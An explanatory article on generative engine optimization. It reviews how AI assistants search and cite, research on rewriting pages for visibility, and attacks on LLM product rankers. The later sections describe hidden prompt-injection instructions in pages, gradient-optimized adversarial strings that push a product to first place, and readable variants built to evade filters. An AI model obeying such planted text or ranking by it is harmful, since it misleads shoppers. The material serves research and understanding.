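# Generative engine optimization: text written to win a language model's recommendation

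## How a language model comes to recommend a product

Generative engine optimization (GEO) means changing content so that a generative engine cites, uses or recommends it more. A generative engine is a search or chat system that retrieves documents and has a large language model write one answer from them, often with citations. Examples include ChatGPT's web search, Perplexity and Google's AI Overviews (the written summaries above Google's list of results). Aggarwal, Kalyan and colleagues coined both terms in *GEO* (2023). They argued that website owners had little control over how such systems used their content, and they offered methods to regain some. The paper came out on 16 November 2023, nine months after Microsoft launched Bing Chat, according to Rijo's trade-press history in *Explaining GEO* (2026). Marketers also call much the same work "answer engine optimization".

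Search engine optimization (SEO), the older practice, means changing pages so that they rank higher in search results. Users then choose from those results themselves by scanning the titles, opening a few pages and comparing them. An assistant (here, any generative engine, chatbot or shopping agent that recommends, ranks or buys for a user) does much of that comparing and returns a shortlist or a single name. The seller therefore needs the model to select its product before the user sees it.

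People disagree about how much generative engine optimization differs from ordinary search engine optimization (SEO). In a guide for site owners published on 15 May 2026, Google (2026) maintains that ordinary SEO still applies, because its AI features fetch pages through the same core ranking systems, and that nobody needs to rewrite content specially for AI. That advice covers only Google Search.

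### Whether the assistant searches at all

Suppose a shopper asks an assistant for a quiet dehumidifier for a small basement, under $200, and a manufacturer put up a page last month describing one. That page can affect the answer only if the assistant searches the web. According to OpenAI's help page *Searching the web with ChatGPT*, ChatGPT may start a search automatically when a question would benefit from current information. If it doesn't search, the answer relies on what the model learned in training, which would not include the new page.

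Assistants differ widely in how often they search the web. In *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026) sent the same 1,000 real user prompts to four models through their developer interfaces. GPT-5.3 searched the web on 140 of them, DeepSeek-v4-flash on 584, Grok-4.3 on 766 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 825. Some of the variation comes from the operator's standing instructions. When the researchers gave OpenAI's o4-mini the search instructions written for GPT-5.3, its searches fell from 634 to 478, still more than three times GPT-5.3's count.

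The subject and wording of a query also matter. In conversations that users donated to the same study, shopping was among the topics that most often set off a search. But *Measuring GEO Visibility* (2026) collects figures showing that Google's AI Overviews appeared for only 17.4% of a set of Amazon retail queries, against 94.6% of a set of explanatory questions. Phrasing probably explains part of that gap. *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (Martinez, 2026), a survey of 45 studies, cites an audit of trending Google queries in which Overviews appeared for 13.7% of all queries and 64.7% of those phrased as questions. The manufacturer can't change any of this, and has no record of the conversations in which the assistant never searched.

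### Queries, retrieval and the context

When search is on, the assistant rarely searches for the shopper's exact words. OpenAI says that ChatGPT typically rewrites a question into one or more targeted queries, and that it may draw on saved memories to do so. For example, a vegan in San Francisco who asks for nearby restaurants may get results for vegan ones. In a similar step that Google calls "query fan-out," the model issues several related queries at once.

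*Understanding ChatGPT Citations* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) recorded ChatGPT's search queries from the data its website sends to the browser. Across 80 questions, each run 20 times, GPT-5.5 Instant issued an average of 1.45 queries per run and never used the user's exact wording. For questions in Chinese, it searched only in English in about 70% of runs. On a smaller set of questions, GPT-5.4 Thinking issued nearly 12 queries per run over about three rounds, and its queries were narrower in the later rounds.

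An assistant may make part of its choice before it has fetched a page. Rijo reports a consultant's check of 27 ChatGPT conversations, in 21 of which the first search already named a brand that the user had never typed. When ChatGPT put a brand into its own query, the answer mentioned that brand in 68.9% of cases, compared with 2.1% for brands that appeared only in the search results. The sample is tiny, but OpenAI's *Shopping with ChatGPT Search* also lists the model's own response, generated before it considers any new search results, among the factors that determine which products appear. A well-known dehumidifier brand may therefore start with an advantage that its rivals cannot remove by editing their pages.

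The manufacturer has more ways to influence retrieval, the step that finds candidate documents. It can give crawlers access to its site, which is required for inclusion. Google requires a page to be in its index and eligible to appear with a snippet, and OpenAI requires access for its search crawler but doesn't guarantee placement. The manufacturer can also edit the page's title and text, and send prices and specifications directly through a product feed. It can try to get other sites to write about the machine, which matters because assistants rely on particular sites. Amani and colleagues found that Reddit and YouTube were at the top of the results that ChatGPT and Grok received, but were not among the leading sites in Claude's.

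The pages a system retrieves for the same question vary widely from run to run. In the traces of Jiang and colleagues, a GPT-5.5 Instant run returned about 23 main candidate pages and cited 6.5, counting supporting pages attached to a citation. Over 20 runs of one question, the system retrieved 132 different addresses on average. Of these, 44.5% appeared in only one run, and fewer than 8% appeared in 14 or more. A manufacturer therefore learns very little from asking its question once and finding its page missing.

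The system then reranks the candidates and places the top ones in the context, the text the model is given when it writes. Martinez judges relevance to the question and position in the context to be the two influences with the most reproducible support. The seller can work on relevance, but position also depends on a score it never sees and on rival pages it can read but not change.

For product carousels, OpenAI says that ChatGPT weighs structured data, such as price and description, along with other third-party content. It says that ChatGPT ranks the merchants for a chosen product by availability, price, quality and whether they make the item or are its primary seller. OpenAI also says that the product results are not ads and that it does not verify reviews and ratings. It says that its separate shopping research feature reads product pages directly and avoids spammy sites.

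### The answer and the shopper's choice

An assistant may not cite a page in its context, and it may cite a page without recommending the product described there. For example, it can take a noise measurement from the manufacturer's page and then suggest a competitor's machine. Assistants also often use pages they don't cite. Amani and colleagues broke answers into single claims and found that, on ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, between 14% and 53% of the claims rested on search results the assistant had retrieved but not cited. Counting citations therefore misses some of the influence a seller's text has on the answer.

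Shoppers seldom check the sources behind an answer. *Answer Bubbles* (2026) summarizes a Pew Research study which found that Google users clicked on ordinary results about half as often when an AI Overview appeared, and clicked on a source inside the Overview in 1% of visits. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026), an analysis of a month of browsing by 900 American adults, also found that sessions ended more often when an Overview appeared.

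People do act on assistants' recommendations. Iannelli and Ai (2026), in *Straight to the Product*, linked panel members' conversations with assistants to their later browsing at twenty large retailers. Visits to a named product's page within a day rose from 0.02 per 100 answers in the same people's earlier weeks to 2.07. On days when a shopper opened any product page at the named store, 44% saw a product from their own answer, compared with 1.5% for a matched answer given to somebody else. Yet 89% of store visits after a recommendation carried no trace of the assistant, often because the shopper had gone to a search engine first, in which case the manufacturer's records would show an ordinary search visit. The study counts visits rather than purchases, and it is observational, so some shoppers may have had the product in mind before they asked. Iannelli and Ai work for Scrunch AI, which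 sells GEO tools.

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) tested how much an assistant's wording can affect what people choose. In the experiment, 2,012 people picked an e-book from a real catalogue in which the researchers had randomly marked a fifth of the titles as sponsored. With a conventional search page that ranked sponsored titles higher, 22.4% of participants chose one, barely above the 20% expected by chance. With a chatbot that listed those titles first but described them neutrally, 26.8% did, a difference that was not statistically significant. With a chatbot instructed to persuade, 61.2% did, and fewer than a quarter of its users reported noticing any bias. The figures do not measure the effect of GEO, because the chatbot's operator steered the recommendations, but they suggest that a seller has more to gain from the assistant's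 praise than from first place in its list.

### Direct and total effects

Researchers with white-box access to a model hold its internal parameters and can compute how a small change in the input would shift the output. With black-box access, they can only submit text and read the output. Sellers have only black-box access to commercial assistants, and they cannot see the candidate pages or the reranking scores either. Google now gives site owners a report on how their pages perform in its AI features, and monitoring firms send assistants fixed sets of questions and log the answers. Attempts to reproduce an assistant's citations from outside remain rough. In a comparison by Jiang and colleagues, Google results and OpenAI's developer interface together recovered only 26.2% of the addresses that GPT-5.5 cited on ChatGPT's own site. Sellers can also use white-box access to a freely downloadable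 model to tune their text, and hope that the result works on commercial assistants too.

Martinez writes the page's chances as a product of three probabilities:

Pr(cited) = Pr(search on) × Pr(retrieved | search on) × Pr(cited | retrieved)

The vertical bar means "given that", and "retrieved" means that the page survived reranking and reached the context. The identity is the chain rule of probability, and it holds exactly if the assistant cites only pages it retrieved. This is nearly true in practice, since only about 5% of the addresses ChatGPT cited in the donated conversations came from outside its search results.

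If a model searches for 40% of its answers, reads the manufacturer's page in 10% of those, and cites the page half the time it reads it, then it cites the page in 0.4 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.02, or 2%, of all answers. The first rate is close to the 42.2% of ChatGPT runs that returned any citation in *Don't Measure Once* (2026), a study of repeated prompts; the other two rates are invented. A monitoring tool that discarded every answer written without a search would report 5%.

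Suppose the manufacturer rewrites the page so well that the model cites it every time, but drops phrases the search system had been matching.

| | Search on | Retrieved | Cited once retrieved | Cited overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original page | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.02 |
| Rewrite, retrieval unchanged | 0.4 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.04 |
| Rewrite, retrieval halved | 0.4 | 0.05 | 1.0 | 0.02 |

An edit that multiplies the last factor by *a* and the middle one by *b* multiplies the whole by *ab*, so it helps only when *ab* is greater than 1. Doubling the last factor while halving the middle one gains nothing. Because no probability can exceed 1, better persuasion alone can at most double the page's citations in this example, while better retrieval could in principle raise them tenfold.

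The direct effect of an edit is its effect once the model reads the document, and the total effect is its effect through the whole chain from search to answer. In the table, the direct effect is a doubling in both rewritten cases, but the total effect is a doubling in one and zero in the other. A fixed-context test measures only the direct effect, because the experimenters always give the model the edited document. The 2023 GEO experiment and most of those that followed were fixed-context tests.

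Martinez defines the direct effect of a change *T* to a document *d* as the expected value of *m*(*Y*(*T*(*d*))) − *m*(*Y*(*d*)), where *Y* is the answer and *m* is whatever the experimenter counts, such as citations. The definition uses an expected value because the same question yields different answers from run to run, so a single answer from before the edit and one from after could differ by chance. The same rewrite can also have less effect, or none, if rivals edit their own pages in the meantime.

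### Rival texts and one chooser

Sellers have tried four main kinds of text. The mildest is the rewritten page, which a person or a language model revises to be clearer, more quotable or more authoritative in tone. A machine-optimized listing is a product description with added words or characters that an algorithm has found, by repeated trial, to raise the product's rank with a model. These additions need not make sense to people. Hidden instructions tell the model to favour a product and are placed where shoppers are unlikely to look. Planted third-party articles put the seller's claims on other websites, where they can pass for independent opinion.

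Hidden instructions rely on prompt injection, in which a model treats text placed in a document or link as an instruction. This is possible because the model receives its operator's rules, the shopper's question and the retrieved pages as one run of text. Developers train it to treat the pages as material to report on, but the format doesn't enforce this distinction, so a sentence in a product page can work like a command from the user.

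All four kinds of text reach the model by the same route, so the technique alone does not distinguish honest optimization from manipulation. Martinez proposes asking whether the edit keeps the facts true, whether its statistics and reviews are genuine, whether it informs the reader or issues commands to the model, and whether it discloses the commercial interest. An honest rewrite passes, but a fluent one with an invented statistic fails and may be harder to catch than a string of gibberish.

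The dehumidifier contest is an example of a more general situation, in which rival parties submit text, a model chooses between them, and the user it chooses for sees little of what they submitted. Each party gains by learning what the model responds to, whether or not that has anything to do with the quality of the goods. The shopper gets a better-informed answer when the model responds to quality, but is worse off when it responds to something else, and may never learn that one of the pages the assistant read described a quieter machine.

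## Rewriting a web page to be cited more

The dehumidifier manufacturer's simplest option is to rewrite its own page. Aggarwal and colleagues ran the first large test of whether that works and presented their paper at KDD, a data-mining conference, in August 2024. Much of the later research on generative engine optimization reuses their queries and scoring.

### The GEO-bench experiment

The team first built GEO-bench, a set of 10,000 queries from nine sources. Three of the sources contain real Bing or Google searches. The others include essay questions from All Souls College, Oxford, questions from a Reddit forum for plain-language explanations, trending questions on Perplexity, and questions that GPT-4 wrote to add variety. About 80% of the queries ask for information, and only 10% are transactional, such as shopping searches. The team attached the text of Google's top five results to each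 query and reserved 1,000 queries for testing.

The researchers gave GPT-3.5 Turbo each test query with its five texts and told it to answer only from those texts, with a citation straight after every sentence. They then picked one of the five at random, had GPT-3.5 rewrite it, replaced the original with the new version and asked for the answer again. They tried nine rewrites of the same text, one at a time. To even out variation between runs, they sampled five answers per condition, repeated the experiment with five random seeds and averaged the results.

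Three of the rewrites add evidence to the page (statistics, quotations or citations of credible sources). "Keyword stuffing", an old SEO tactic, adds more words from the query. The other five change the style, making the page more fluent, easier to understand, more authoritative, more technical or richer in unusual words.

### Position-adjusted word count

A page of search results has ranks, but a written answer doesn't, so the researchers needed another way to measure a source's visibility. Their simplest measure is the share of the answer's words that sit in sentences citing the source. If a sentence cites several sources, they divide its words equally. Position-adjusted word count (PAWC) also gives later sentences less weight:

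Word count(*c*) = (Σ |*s*| over sentences citing *c*) ÷ (Σ |*s*| over all sentences)

PAWC(*c*) = (Σ |*s*| · e^(−pos(*s*)/*n*) over sentences citing *c*) ÷ (Σ |*s*| over all sentences)

Here |*s*| is the number of words in sentence *s*, pos(*s*) is its position in the answer, and *n* is the number of sentences. Aggarwal and colleagues don't state whether positions start at 0 or 1. The invented example below starts at 1 and uses a three-sentence answer that draws on the manufacturer's page and a review site.

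| Sentence | Words | Cites | Weight | Manufacturer | Review site |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | Manufacturer | e^(−1/3) = 0.717 | 8.60 | 0 |
| 2 | 10 | Both | e^(−2/3) = 0.513 | 2.57 | 2.57 |
| 3 | 18 | Review site | e^(−1) = 0.368 | 0 | 6.62 |
| Total | 40 | | | 11.17 | 9.19 |

Dividing by the 40 words gives a PAWC of 0.279 for the manufacturer and 0.230 for the review site. The researchers then rescale the scores so that those of all the sources in an answer add up to 100%, which gives 54.9% and 45.1%. The review site has 57.5% of the words, but the manufacturer has the higher PAWC because its sentence comes first. Counting positions from 0 would multiply every weight by the same number, so the rescaled shares would not change.

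The discount is mild, because the first sentence has less than e (about 2.7) times the weight of the last, however long the answer is. Aggarwal and colleagues based the discount on studies of clicks in ranked search results. They did not measure which parts of a generated answer people read, so PAWC assumes that earlier citations get more attention, as Martinez points out.

The team's second measure was "subjective impression". GPT-3.5 rated each citation on seven criteria, including its relevance, its influence on the answer and how likely a user would be to click it. Such raw ratings are poorly calibrated, so the researchers rescaled them to the same mean and variance as PAWC.

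### What the nine rewrites did

| Rewrite | PAWC | Change in PAWC | Subjective impression |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.3 | | 19.3 |
| Quotations added | 27.2 | +41% | 24.7 |
| Statistics added | 25.2 | +31% | 23.7 |
| More fluent | 24.7 | +28% | 21.9 |
| Citations added | 24.6 | +27% | 21.9 |
| Technical terms | 22.7 | +18% | 21.4 |
| Easier to understand | 22.0 | +14% | 20.5 |
| More authoritative | 21.3 | +10% | 22.9 |
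| Unusual words | 20.5 | +6% | 20.4 |
| Keyword stuffing | 17.7 | −8% | 20.2 |

The well-known claim that GEO can raise visibility by "up to 40%" comes from the top row of results. Five sources share each answer, so an equal split would give each 20%, and the unedited page had 19.3%. Adding quotations raised its share by 7.9 percentage points, a 41% increase. In a 200-word answer, that is equivalent to roughly 16 more words attributed to the page. Because the shares add up to 100%, the other four sources lost about two points each on average.

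The 41% gain does not measure traffic, because the experiment had no readers to click, or retrieval, because the model received all five texts every time. Martinez notes that commercial writing often presents the figure as a general promise of ranking highly in ChatGPT.

The benefit of quotations is stable across versions of the paper, but the harm from keyword stuffing is less certain. In the version that Aggarwal and colleagues submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference, quotations raised PAWC from 19.8 for the unedited page to 27.1, a gain of 37%, while keyword stuffing left it unchanged. Even in the published version, where keyword stuffing lowered PAWC, it slightly raised the other measure, GPT-3.5's ratings.

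The best edit depended on the subject. Adding statistics helped most with questions about law and government, debates and matters of opinion. Adding quotations worked best for people, society and history, and an authoritative tone worked best in debates. On a subset of 200 queries, making a page more fluent and also adding statistics beat any single edit by more than 5.5%.

### Starting rank and the Perplexity test

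In a separate test, the team rewrote all five sources at once and compared the effects by Google rank. When every page added citations, the visibility of the fifth-ranked page rose by 115.1%, while that of the top-ranked page fell by 30.3%. Adding quotations or statistics produced the same pattern, with gains of nearly 100% for the fifth-ranked page and losses of more than 20% for the top-ranked one. Making every page more fluent changed little at any rank. Aggarwal and colleagues concluded that GEO could help small publishers compete with large ones, since a generative model reads the text and doesn't depend on the links that raise large sites in Google's rankings.

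These percentages are relative to starting shares that the paper does not report. Suppose the top page started with 35% of the answer and the fifth with 5%. After those changes they would have 24.4% and 10.8%, so the top page would still be well ahead. The test also did not measure what happens when only the fifth-ranked page is edited. A small publisher outside Google's top five would not have been in the experiment.

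The researchers also tested the rewrites on Perplexity, a commercial product, using 200 of the test queries. Perplexity did not let users choose which web pages it read, so the researchers uploaded the five texts as files and made sure that the answers used only those. Adding quotations raised PAWC from 24.1 to 29.1. Adding statistics raised it only to 26.2, but raised the subjective score from 24.7 to 33.9, a gain of 37%. Adding citations raised PAWC to 26.8 but lowered the subjective score to 19.0. Keyword stuffing reduced PAWC by about 9%. The test shows that the main result was not limited to GPT-3.5 with the researchers' own instructions, but it bypassed Perplexity's search, just as the main experiment bypassed Google's.

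### What the experiment left out

The experiment was a fixed-context test, so it measured only the direct effect of each edit. Aggarwal and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test how the edits affect search rankings, but they expected little effect because the edits do not change a site's domain name or incoming links. Two later benchmarks, C-SEO Bench and SAGEO Arena, examine rival edits and the search stage.

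The same model, GPT-3.5, rewrote the pages, wrote the answers and rated the citations. A model may favour text that resembles its own, so some of the gain may come from GPT-3.5's style rather than from the added evidence. PAWC is less exposed to any such bias than the subjective score because it only counts words and positions, but it still depends on which sources GPT-3.5 cited.

The most serious gap for a shopper is that nobody checked whether the added statistics and quotations were true. In one of the paper's examples, on a question about robots replacing workers, the rewriter added "a staggering 70% increase in robotic involvement" over the last decade to the page. The example gives no source for the number, and the page's visibility rose by 65.5%. The experiment can't distinguish a manufacturer that measures its dehumidifier's noise and publishes the figure from one that makes the figure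 up, because both are adding a statistic.

Marketers soon adopted the method. *Generative Search Optimization*, a guide from the marketing agency Seer Interactive, combines similar edits into a single "mega-prompt" for a language model. The prompt calls for "relevant and persuasive statistics" that strengthen the argument "without altering information". A model can do both only if someone gives it real figures.

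### AutoGEO: learning rules from an engine's choices

The nine rewrites were the researchers' guesses about what would work. *What Generative Search Engines Like and How to Optimize Web Content Cooperatively* (Wu, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) instead introduces AutoGEO, a system that extracts rules from thousands of the engines' answers and then rewrites pages to follow them.

For each training query, a generative engine answers from five documents. AutoGEO scores the documents' visibility and selects the two with the largest difference. It then uses language models in four steps:

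1. An explainer reads the query and both documents, and is told which one won. It writes down why the engine probably preferred that one.
2. An extractor turns the explanation into short general statements.
3. A merger combines tens of thousands of these statements into candidate rules. They don't fit into one prompt, so it merges them in batches and then merges the results.
4. A filter removes anything that depends on a particular query.

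The final list contains advice a good editor would give, such as stating the conclusion first, covering the whole topic, citing credible sources, defining technical terms and avoiding promotional language. For shopping queries, it adds model numbers, technical specifications and a comparison of pros and cons.

Wu and colleagues labelled the rules with keywords and compared the lists. The lists for Gemini, GPT and Claude engines overlapped by 79% to 84% on the same research questions. The list for shopping queries overlapped with those for general queries by only 35% to 40%. The agreement between engines is probably somewhat inflated, because the explainer's instructions suggest reasons to consider, such as completeness, structure and conciseness. Each rule still raised visibility when the researchers tested it alone on a Gemini engine, and each engine responded best to its own list.

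AutoGEO has two rewriters. The larger one gives the rules to Gemini 2.5 Pro and asks it to rewrite the page. The smaller one is Qwen3-1.7B, an open model that the researchers first trained on 4,976 of Gemini's successful rewrites. They then improved it by reinforcement learning. The model writes eight versions of a page, and each version receives a score *R* that adds up three rewards, for the visibility it achieves, the share of rules it follows and how well it keeps the original's key points. The training signal for a version is its advantage over the group:

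*A* = (*R* − mean of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group

Versions with a positive advantage become more likely and the rest less likely. The small rewriter costs about 0.7% as much to run as the large one.

On GEO-bench with a Gemini engine, the large rewriter raised the combined visibility score from 19.44 to 34.92, and the small one raised it to 27.12. The best of the nine older rewrites, making the page more fluent, reached 23.73. On a set of open-ended research questions, the large rewriter more than doubled the score, from 20.18 to 43.76. The paper's headline average improvement of 35.99% matches the two rewriters' average gain over the fluency edit across three sets of queries. Their gain over an unedited page is larger.

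Much of the small rewriter's performance seems to come from following the rules. When Wu and colleagues trained it without the reward for following rules, its score on the research questions fell from 38.53 to 31.41. Without the reward for visibility, it fell only to 34.38. A seller with a good list of rules might therefore do fairly well without constant access to the engine.

### FeatGEO: searching over the features of a page

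*Think Before Writing* (Liu and Xu, 2026) searches for the best combination of page features instead of working on the wording. Its system, FeatGEO, describes a page with 13 numbers. Four cover structure, such as the use of headings and lists. The other nine cover content and language, including the density of statistics, the number of quotations and how authoritative the tone is.

FeatGEO starts from a topic rather than a single query. It generates related questions, finds the pages an engine cites repeatedly across those questions, and estimates those pages' features. An evolutionary algorithm then mixes and mutates the feature values. A language model turns each combination into writing instructions and writes a page that follows them. FeatGEO places the page beside five retrieved competitors and measures its visibility and quality. It keeps the combinations that no other beats on both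 measures and repeats the cycle. The main experiments ran eight rounds of eight combinations each.

FeatGEO raised visibility from 13.34% to 18.31% with GPT-4o-mini as the engine, from 8.89% to 15.35% with Gemini 2.5 Flash, and from 5.20% to 10.17% with Qwen-plus. Quality scores rose slightly with all three. The comparison somewhat favours FeatGEO, because it could try dozens of versions of a page and keep the most visible one, while each of the nine older methods rewrites the page only once.

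In the same experiment, all nine older methods reduced visibility on all three engines, and so did AutoGEO. The edited pages were advertisements written by GPT-4o-mini. When Liu and Xu applied the same methods to pages by human writers, visibility rose by an average of one percentage point. Adding statistics raised it by 2.3 points and AutoGEO raised it by 4.1. Liu and Xu suggest that rewriting helps a page with gaps in its structure or style, but makes a fluent page repetitive and less natural. If so, these methods will become less useful as more sellers publish text written by a model.

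To find out which features mattered, Liu and Xu held each one at its minimum in turn and let the algorithm optimize the other twelve. Visibility fell most when they minimized statistics or cited sources, which agrees with the 2023 experiment. Structure helped modestly but consistently. Fluency and a focus on keywords sometimes lowered visibility.

### AgenticGEO: evolving strategies against a critic

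Testing every candidate page on a real engine is slow and expensive, so Yuan, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *AgenticGEO*, trained a small model, called a critic, to predict how much a given rewriting strategy would help a given page. They had found that the best strategy varied greatly from page to page, and that for nearly half of the pages, none of the nine older strategies worked.

The critic is first trained on the results of a starting set of strategies. A second model then generates variations, for example by changing the tone, the format or the constraints on the rewriter. The critic scores the variations. The system tests only the most promising ones on the engine, plus a few chosen at random, and uses the results to train the critic further. It stores strategies in an archive sorted by type, so that a new strategy competes mainly with similar ones, which prevents one generally successful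 style from displacing all the others.

To rewrite a new page, the critic picks the strategy with the highest predicted gain, and a language model applies it. The critic then picks another strategy based on the rewritten page. The process stops after three rewrites, or earlier if the critic's best predicted gain stops increasing.

With Qwen2.5-32B as the engine, AgenticGEO raised the GEO-bench score from 20.21 to 25.48. AutoGEO reached 23.71, slightly below both the 2023 method of adding quotations (23.76) and a model trained specifically to add quotations (23.92), although Yuan and colleagues call AutoGEO the strongest competitor. After three years of increasingly elaborate systems, the gain over adding quotations was less than two points in this test. The lead was larger on Amazon shopping queries that AgenticGEO had not trained on, where it scored 26.58 and no other method exceeded 21.83.

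Because of the critic, the system needed only 700 results from the engine, 41.2% of the full amount, to reach 98.1% of its best score. The critic was less reliable outside its training data, and its rankings of the starting strategies were clearly worse for shopping queries than for GEO-bench. Yuan and colleagues also argue mathematically that the system approaches the best available strategy over time. If the critic's error shrinks in proportion to 1/√*t* after *t* rounds, the total shortfall after *T* rounds grows like √*T* and the average falls like 1/√*T*. However, this result compares the system with one fixed best strategy, while a commercial engine can change at any time.

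All three systems have now produced results for AutoGEO on GEO-bench queries:

| Test | Page edited | Visibility before | Visibility after AutoGEO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | Retrieved web page | 19.44 | 34.92 |
| Yuan and colleagues | Retrieved web page | 20.21 | 23.71 |
| Liu and Xu | Human-written page | 18.72 | 22.86 |
| Liu and Xu | Model-written advertisement | 13.34 | 11.22 |

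The rows come from different engines and set-ups, so only the change within each row is meaningful. AutoGEO gained 80% in its developers' own test, 17% and 22% in two outside tests, and lost 16% in the last. Wu and colleagues learned the rules from the same engine they tested on, which probably increased their gain. A seller who cannot match the rewriter, the rules and the type of page to the engine should expect results closer to those of the outside tests.

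### Whether the answers get worse

Wu and colleagues describe AutoGEO as "cooperative", meaning it raises a page's visibility without making the engine's answers worse. To check this, they had GPT-4o-mini grade the answers on qualities including clarity, insight and citation accuracy. They also tested two methods that plant instructions in the page instead of rewriting it. On the research questions with the Gemini engine, those methods reached visibility scores of about 31, compared with AutoGEO's 43.76, and lowered the insight score, which AutoGEO raised from 51.07 to 53.79.

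The claim holds up reasonably well for the Gemini and GPT engines, but not for Claude 3 Haiku, the third engine in the study. AutoGEO's large rewriter reduced Haiku's citation precision, the share of citations that correctly support their claims, from 96.51% to 84.98% on the research questions and from 83.45% to 78.78% on GEO-bench. The grades for clarity and insight rose in both cases, so a reader might have preferred the less reliable answers. Haiku dates from March 2024, and newer models may cite more accurately.

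AutoGEO's safeguard against distortion can also miss invented facts. The reward for preserving meaning is based on how many of the original page's key points the new version supports and how many it contradicts. An invented noise measurement can pass because it neither removes nor contradicts any of those points. Yuan and colleagues compared rewrites with their originals and found that AutoGEO's changed the meaning noticeably more than most other methods' did. They warn that AutoGEO may lose information in achieving some of its gains.

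FeatGEO's results suggest that visibility and quality can conflict. In one education example, Liu and Xu's algorithm found a page with 23.7% visibility and a quality score of 87.8, and another with 8.4% visibility and a score of 92.7. The more visible page had more quotations and a more authoritative tone. The conflict was much weaker for food topics.

Those quality scores do not measure truth either. FeatGEO prompts a model to suggest a realistic brand and then write an advertisement for it with "impressive statistics" and "authentic-sounding quotes". The product was not real, but the judge, which scored credibility among other qualities, still gave FeatGEO's advertisements a higher overall quality score than the unoptimized ones.

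Grading the whole answer also doesn't show which source deserved the space. Wu and colleagues chose the page to rewrite at random from the five, so it was usually not the best source. After rewriting, it supplied more than 40% of the answer to the research questions, which left less room for the other four. That may not matter much in an explanation of how dehumidifiers work, if the facts are the same, but it can change which one a shopper is told to buy.

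## Tuning a product listing to be ranked first

Product listings compete for rank in an assistant's recommendations, rather than for a share of the answer as web pages do. If a shopper asks for a dehumidifier and the assistant has ten listings in its context, it may recommend three and leave out the rest. Rank is a simpler measure than citations or word counts, because each product either has one position in the list or is missing from it. Rank also suits automatic search, because a program can change a few words in a listing, ask the model again and keep the change if the product moves up.

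### A string that changes the answer

Kumar and Lakkaraju (2024), in *Manipulating Large Language Models to Increase Product Visibility*, ran an early test that later researchers use as a benchmark. They invented ten coffee machines and wrote a short listing for each, with a name, description, price, customer rating and capacity. They gave all ten listings to Llama-2, an open model from Meta, and asked it for an affordable coffee machine. Llama-2 almost never recommended ColdBrew Master, which cost $199, while some of the others cost $29, $59 or $89.

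The researchers then added a strategic text sequence (STS) to that machine's listing. An STS is a string that a seller adds to a listing to raise its rank. An optimization algorithm finds the string by starting with a row of asterisks and gradually replacing them.

For this the algorithm needs a number that falls as the string improves. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and it assigns a probability to every possible next token. Kumar and Lakkaraju fixed the opening they wanted, a "1." followed by the name of the target product, and calculated how unlikely the model was to write it:

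Loss = −Σ ln Pr(*y*ₜ | prompt, *y*₁ … *y*ₜ₋₁)

Here *y*ₜ is the *t*-th token of the wanted opening, and the prompt contains the ten listings, including the string. Suppose, for example, that the opening has two tokens with probabilities of 0.1 and 0.5. The model writes the whole opening with probability 0.05, so the loss is −ln 0.05, or about 3.0. A string that raises both probabilities to 0.9 lowers the loss to about 0.2. The loss covers only the opening, and the model writes the rest of the answer as it normally would.

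With white-box access, the algorithm can compute the gradient of the loss, which estimates how much each possible replacement token would raise or lower the loss. This avoids trying every token in every position, which would take far too long. The algorithm picks a random position in the string, uses the gradient to shortlist promising tokens, swaps one in, and repeats. Other researchers had developed this method, called Greedy Coordinate Gradient, to get past the safety training of language models. The finished string is a jumble of word fragments, punctuation and markup because the loss does not reward coherent text.

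ColdBrew Master went from unlisted to first within 100 iterations. One published answer from Llama-2 ranked it first, described it as "relatively inexpensive", and ranked a $349 machine third, but omitted the $29 French press. The string contained no claim about price, and Llama-2 generated that justification itself. A shopper who read only the answer would have seen a recommendation with a plausible reason.

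The string's effect depended heavily on the order of the listings. Kumar and Lakkaraju had tuned it with the ten machines always in the same order, but a real search tool may present them differently each time. When they shuffled the listings across 200 runs, the string raised ColdBrew Master's rank in only about 40% of the runs and made no difference in nearly all the others.

A second machine, QuickBrew Express, shows the risk more clearly. It cost $89, and Llama-2 usually ranked it second. A string tuned on one order of the listings moved it to first place, but when the listings were shuffled, the string lowered the machine's rank about as often as it raised it. ColdBrew Master could hardly fall in rank because the model usually left it out, which probably made its string look safer than it was.

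The fix was to shuffle the listings during optimization too, using a new random order at every iteration, so that the algorithm could not rely on the text that happened to be next to the target. The new string helped ColdBrew Master much more often and almost never hurt it. QuickBrew Express also gained.

The experiment used one product category, one request and a model whose parameters anyone can download, so it did not show whether such a string would work on a commercial assistant.

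### Readable text with the same aim

Shoppers will probably distrust a seller whose listing contains a jumble of symbols. *Are LLMs Reliable Rankers?* (Xing, Li and colleagues, 2025) therefore introduces Rank Anything First (RAF), a method that searches for additions that raise a product's rank and read like ordinary English. Readable text may also escape filters that look for unnatural writing.

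RAF adds text to the listing one token at a time, from left to right, and scores each candidate token on two losses. The ranking loss resembles the one above and falls as the model becomes more likely to name the target first. The readability loss is the negative logarithm of the token's probability given the listing so far, so it is low for a token that follows naturally.

For each position, RAF works in two stages. It first uses gradients to shortlist tokens that promise to do well on both losses, because calculating them exactly for the whole vocabulary would be slow. It then calculates both losses exactly for the shortlisted tokens and combines them:

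Combined loss = *w*(rank) × ranking loss + *w*(read) × readability loss

*w*(read) = β × (*H*max − *H*) ÷ *H*max

*H* is the entropy of the model's prediction for the next token, which measures how uncertain the prediction is, and *H*max is its value when every token is equally likely. β is a constant. If the description so far leaves only one likely next word, *H* is close to zero and RAF gives readability nearly its full weight. If many words would fit, readability counts for less and the ranking loss has more influence.

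Xing and colleagues tested the method on Kumar and Lakkaraju's data, which also includes books and cameras. They used four open models, each with about 7 or 8 billion parameters, shuffled the listings for every run and repeated each test ten times. A product ranked at random among ten products should average 5.5. The table gives average ranks across the three product types for additions of 30 tokens.

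| Ranking model | RAF | STS |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.69 | 6.46 |
| Mistral-7B | 3.18 | 5.68 |
| DeepSeek-7B | 3.84 | 6.38 |
| Vicuna-7B | 3.91 | 6.42 |

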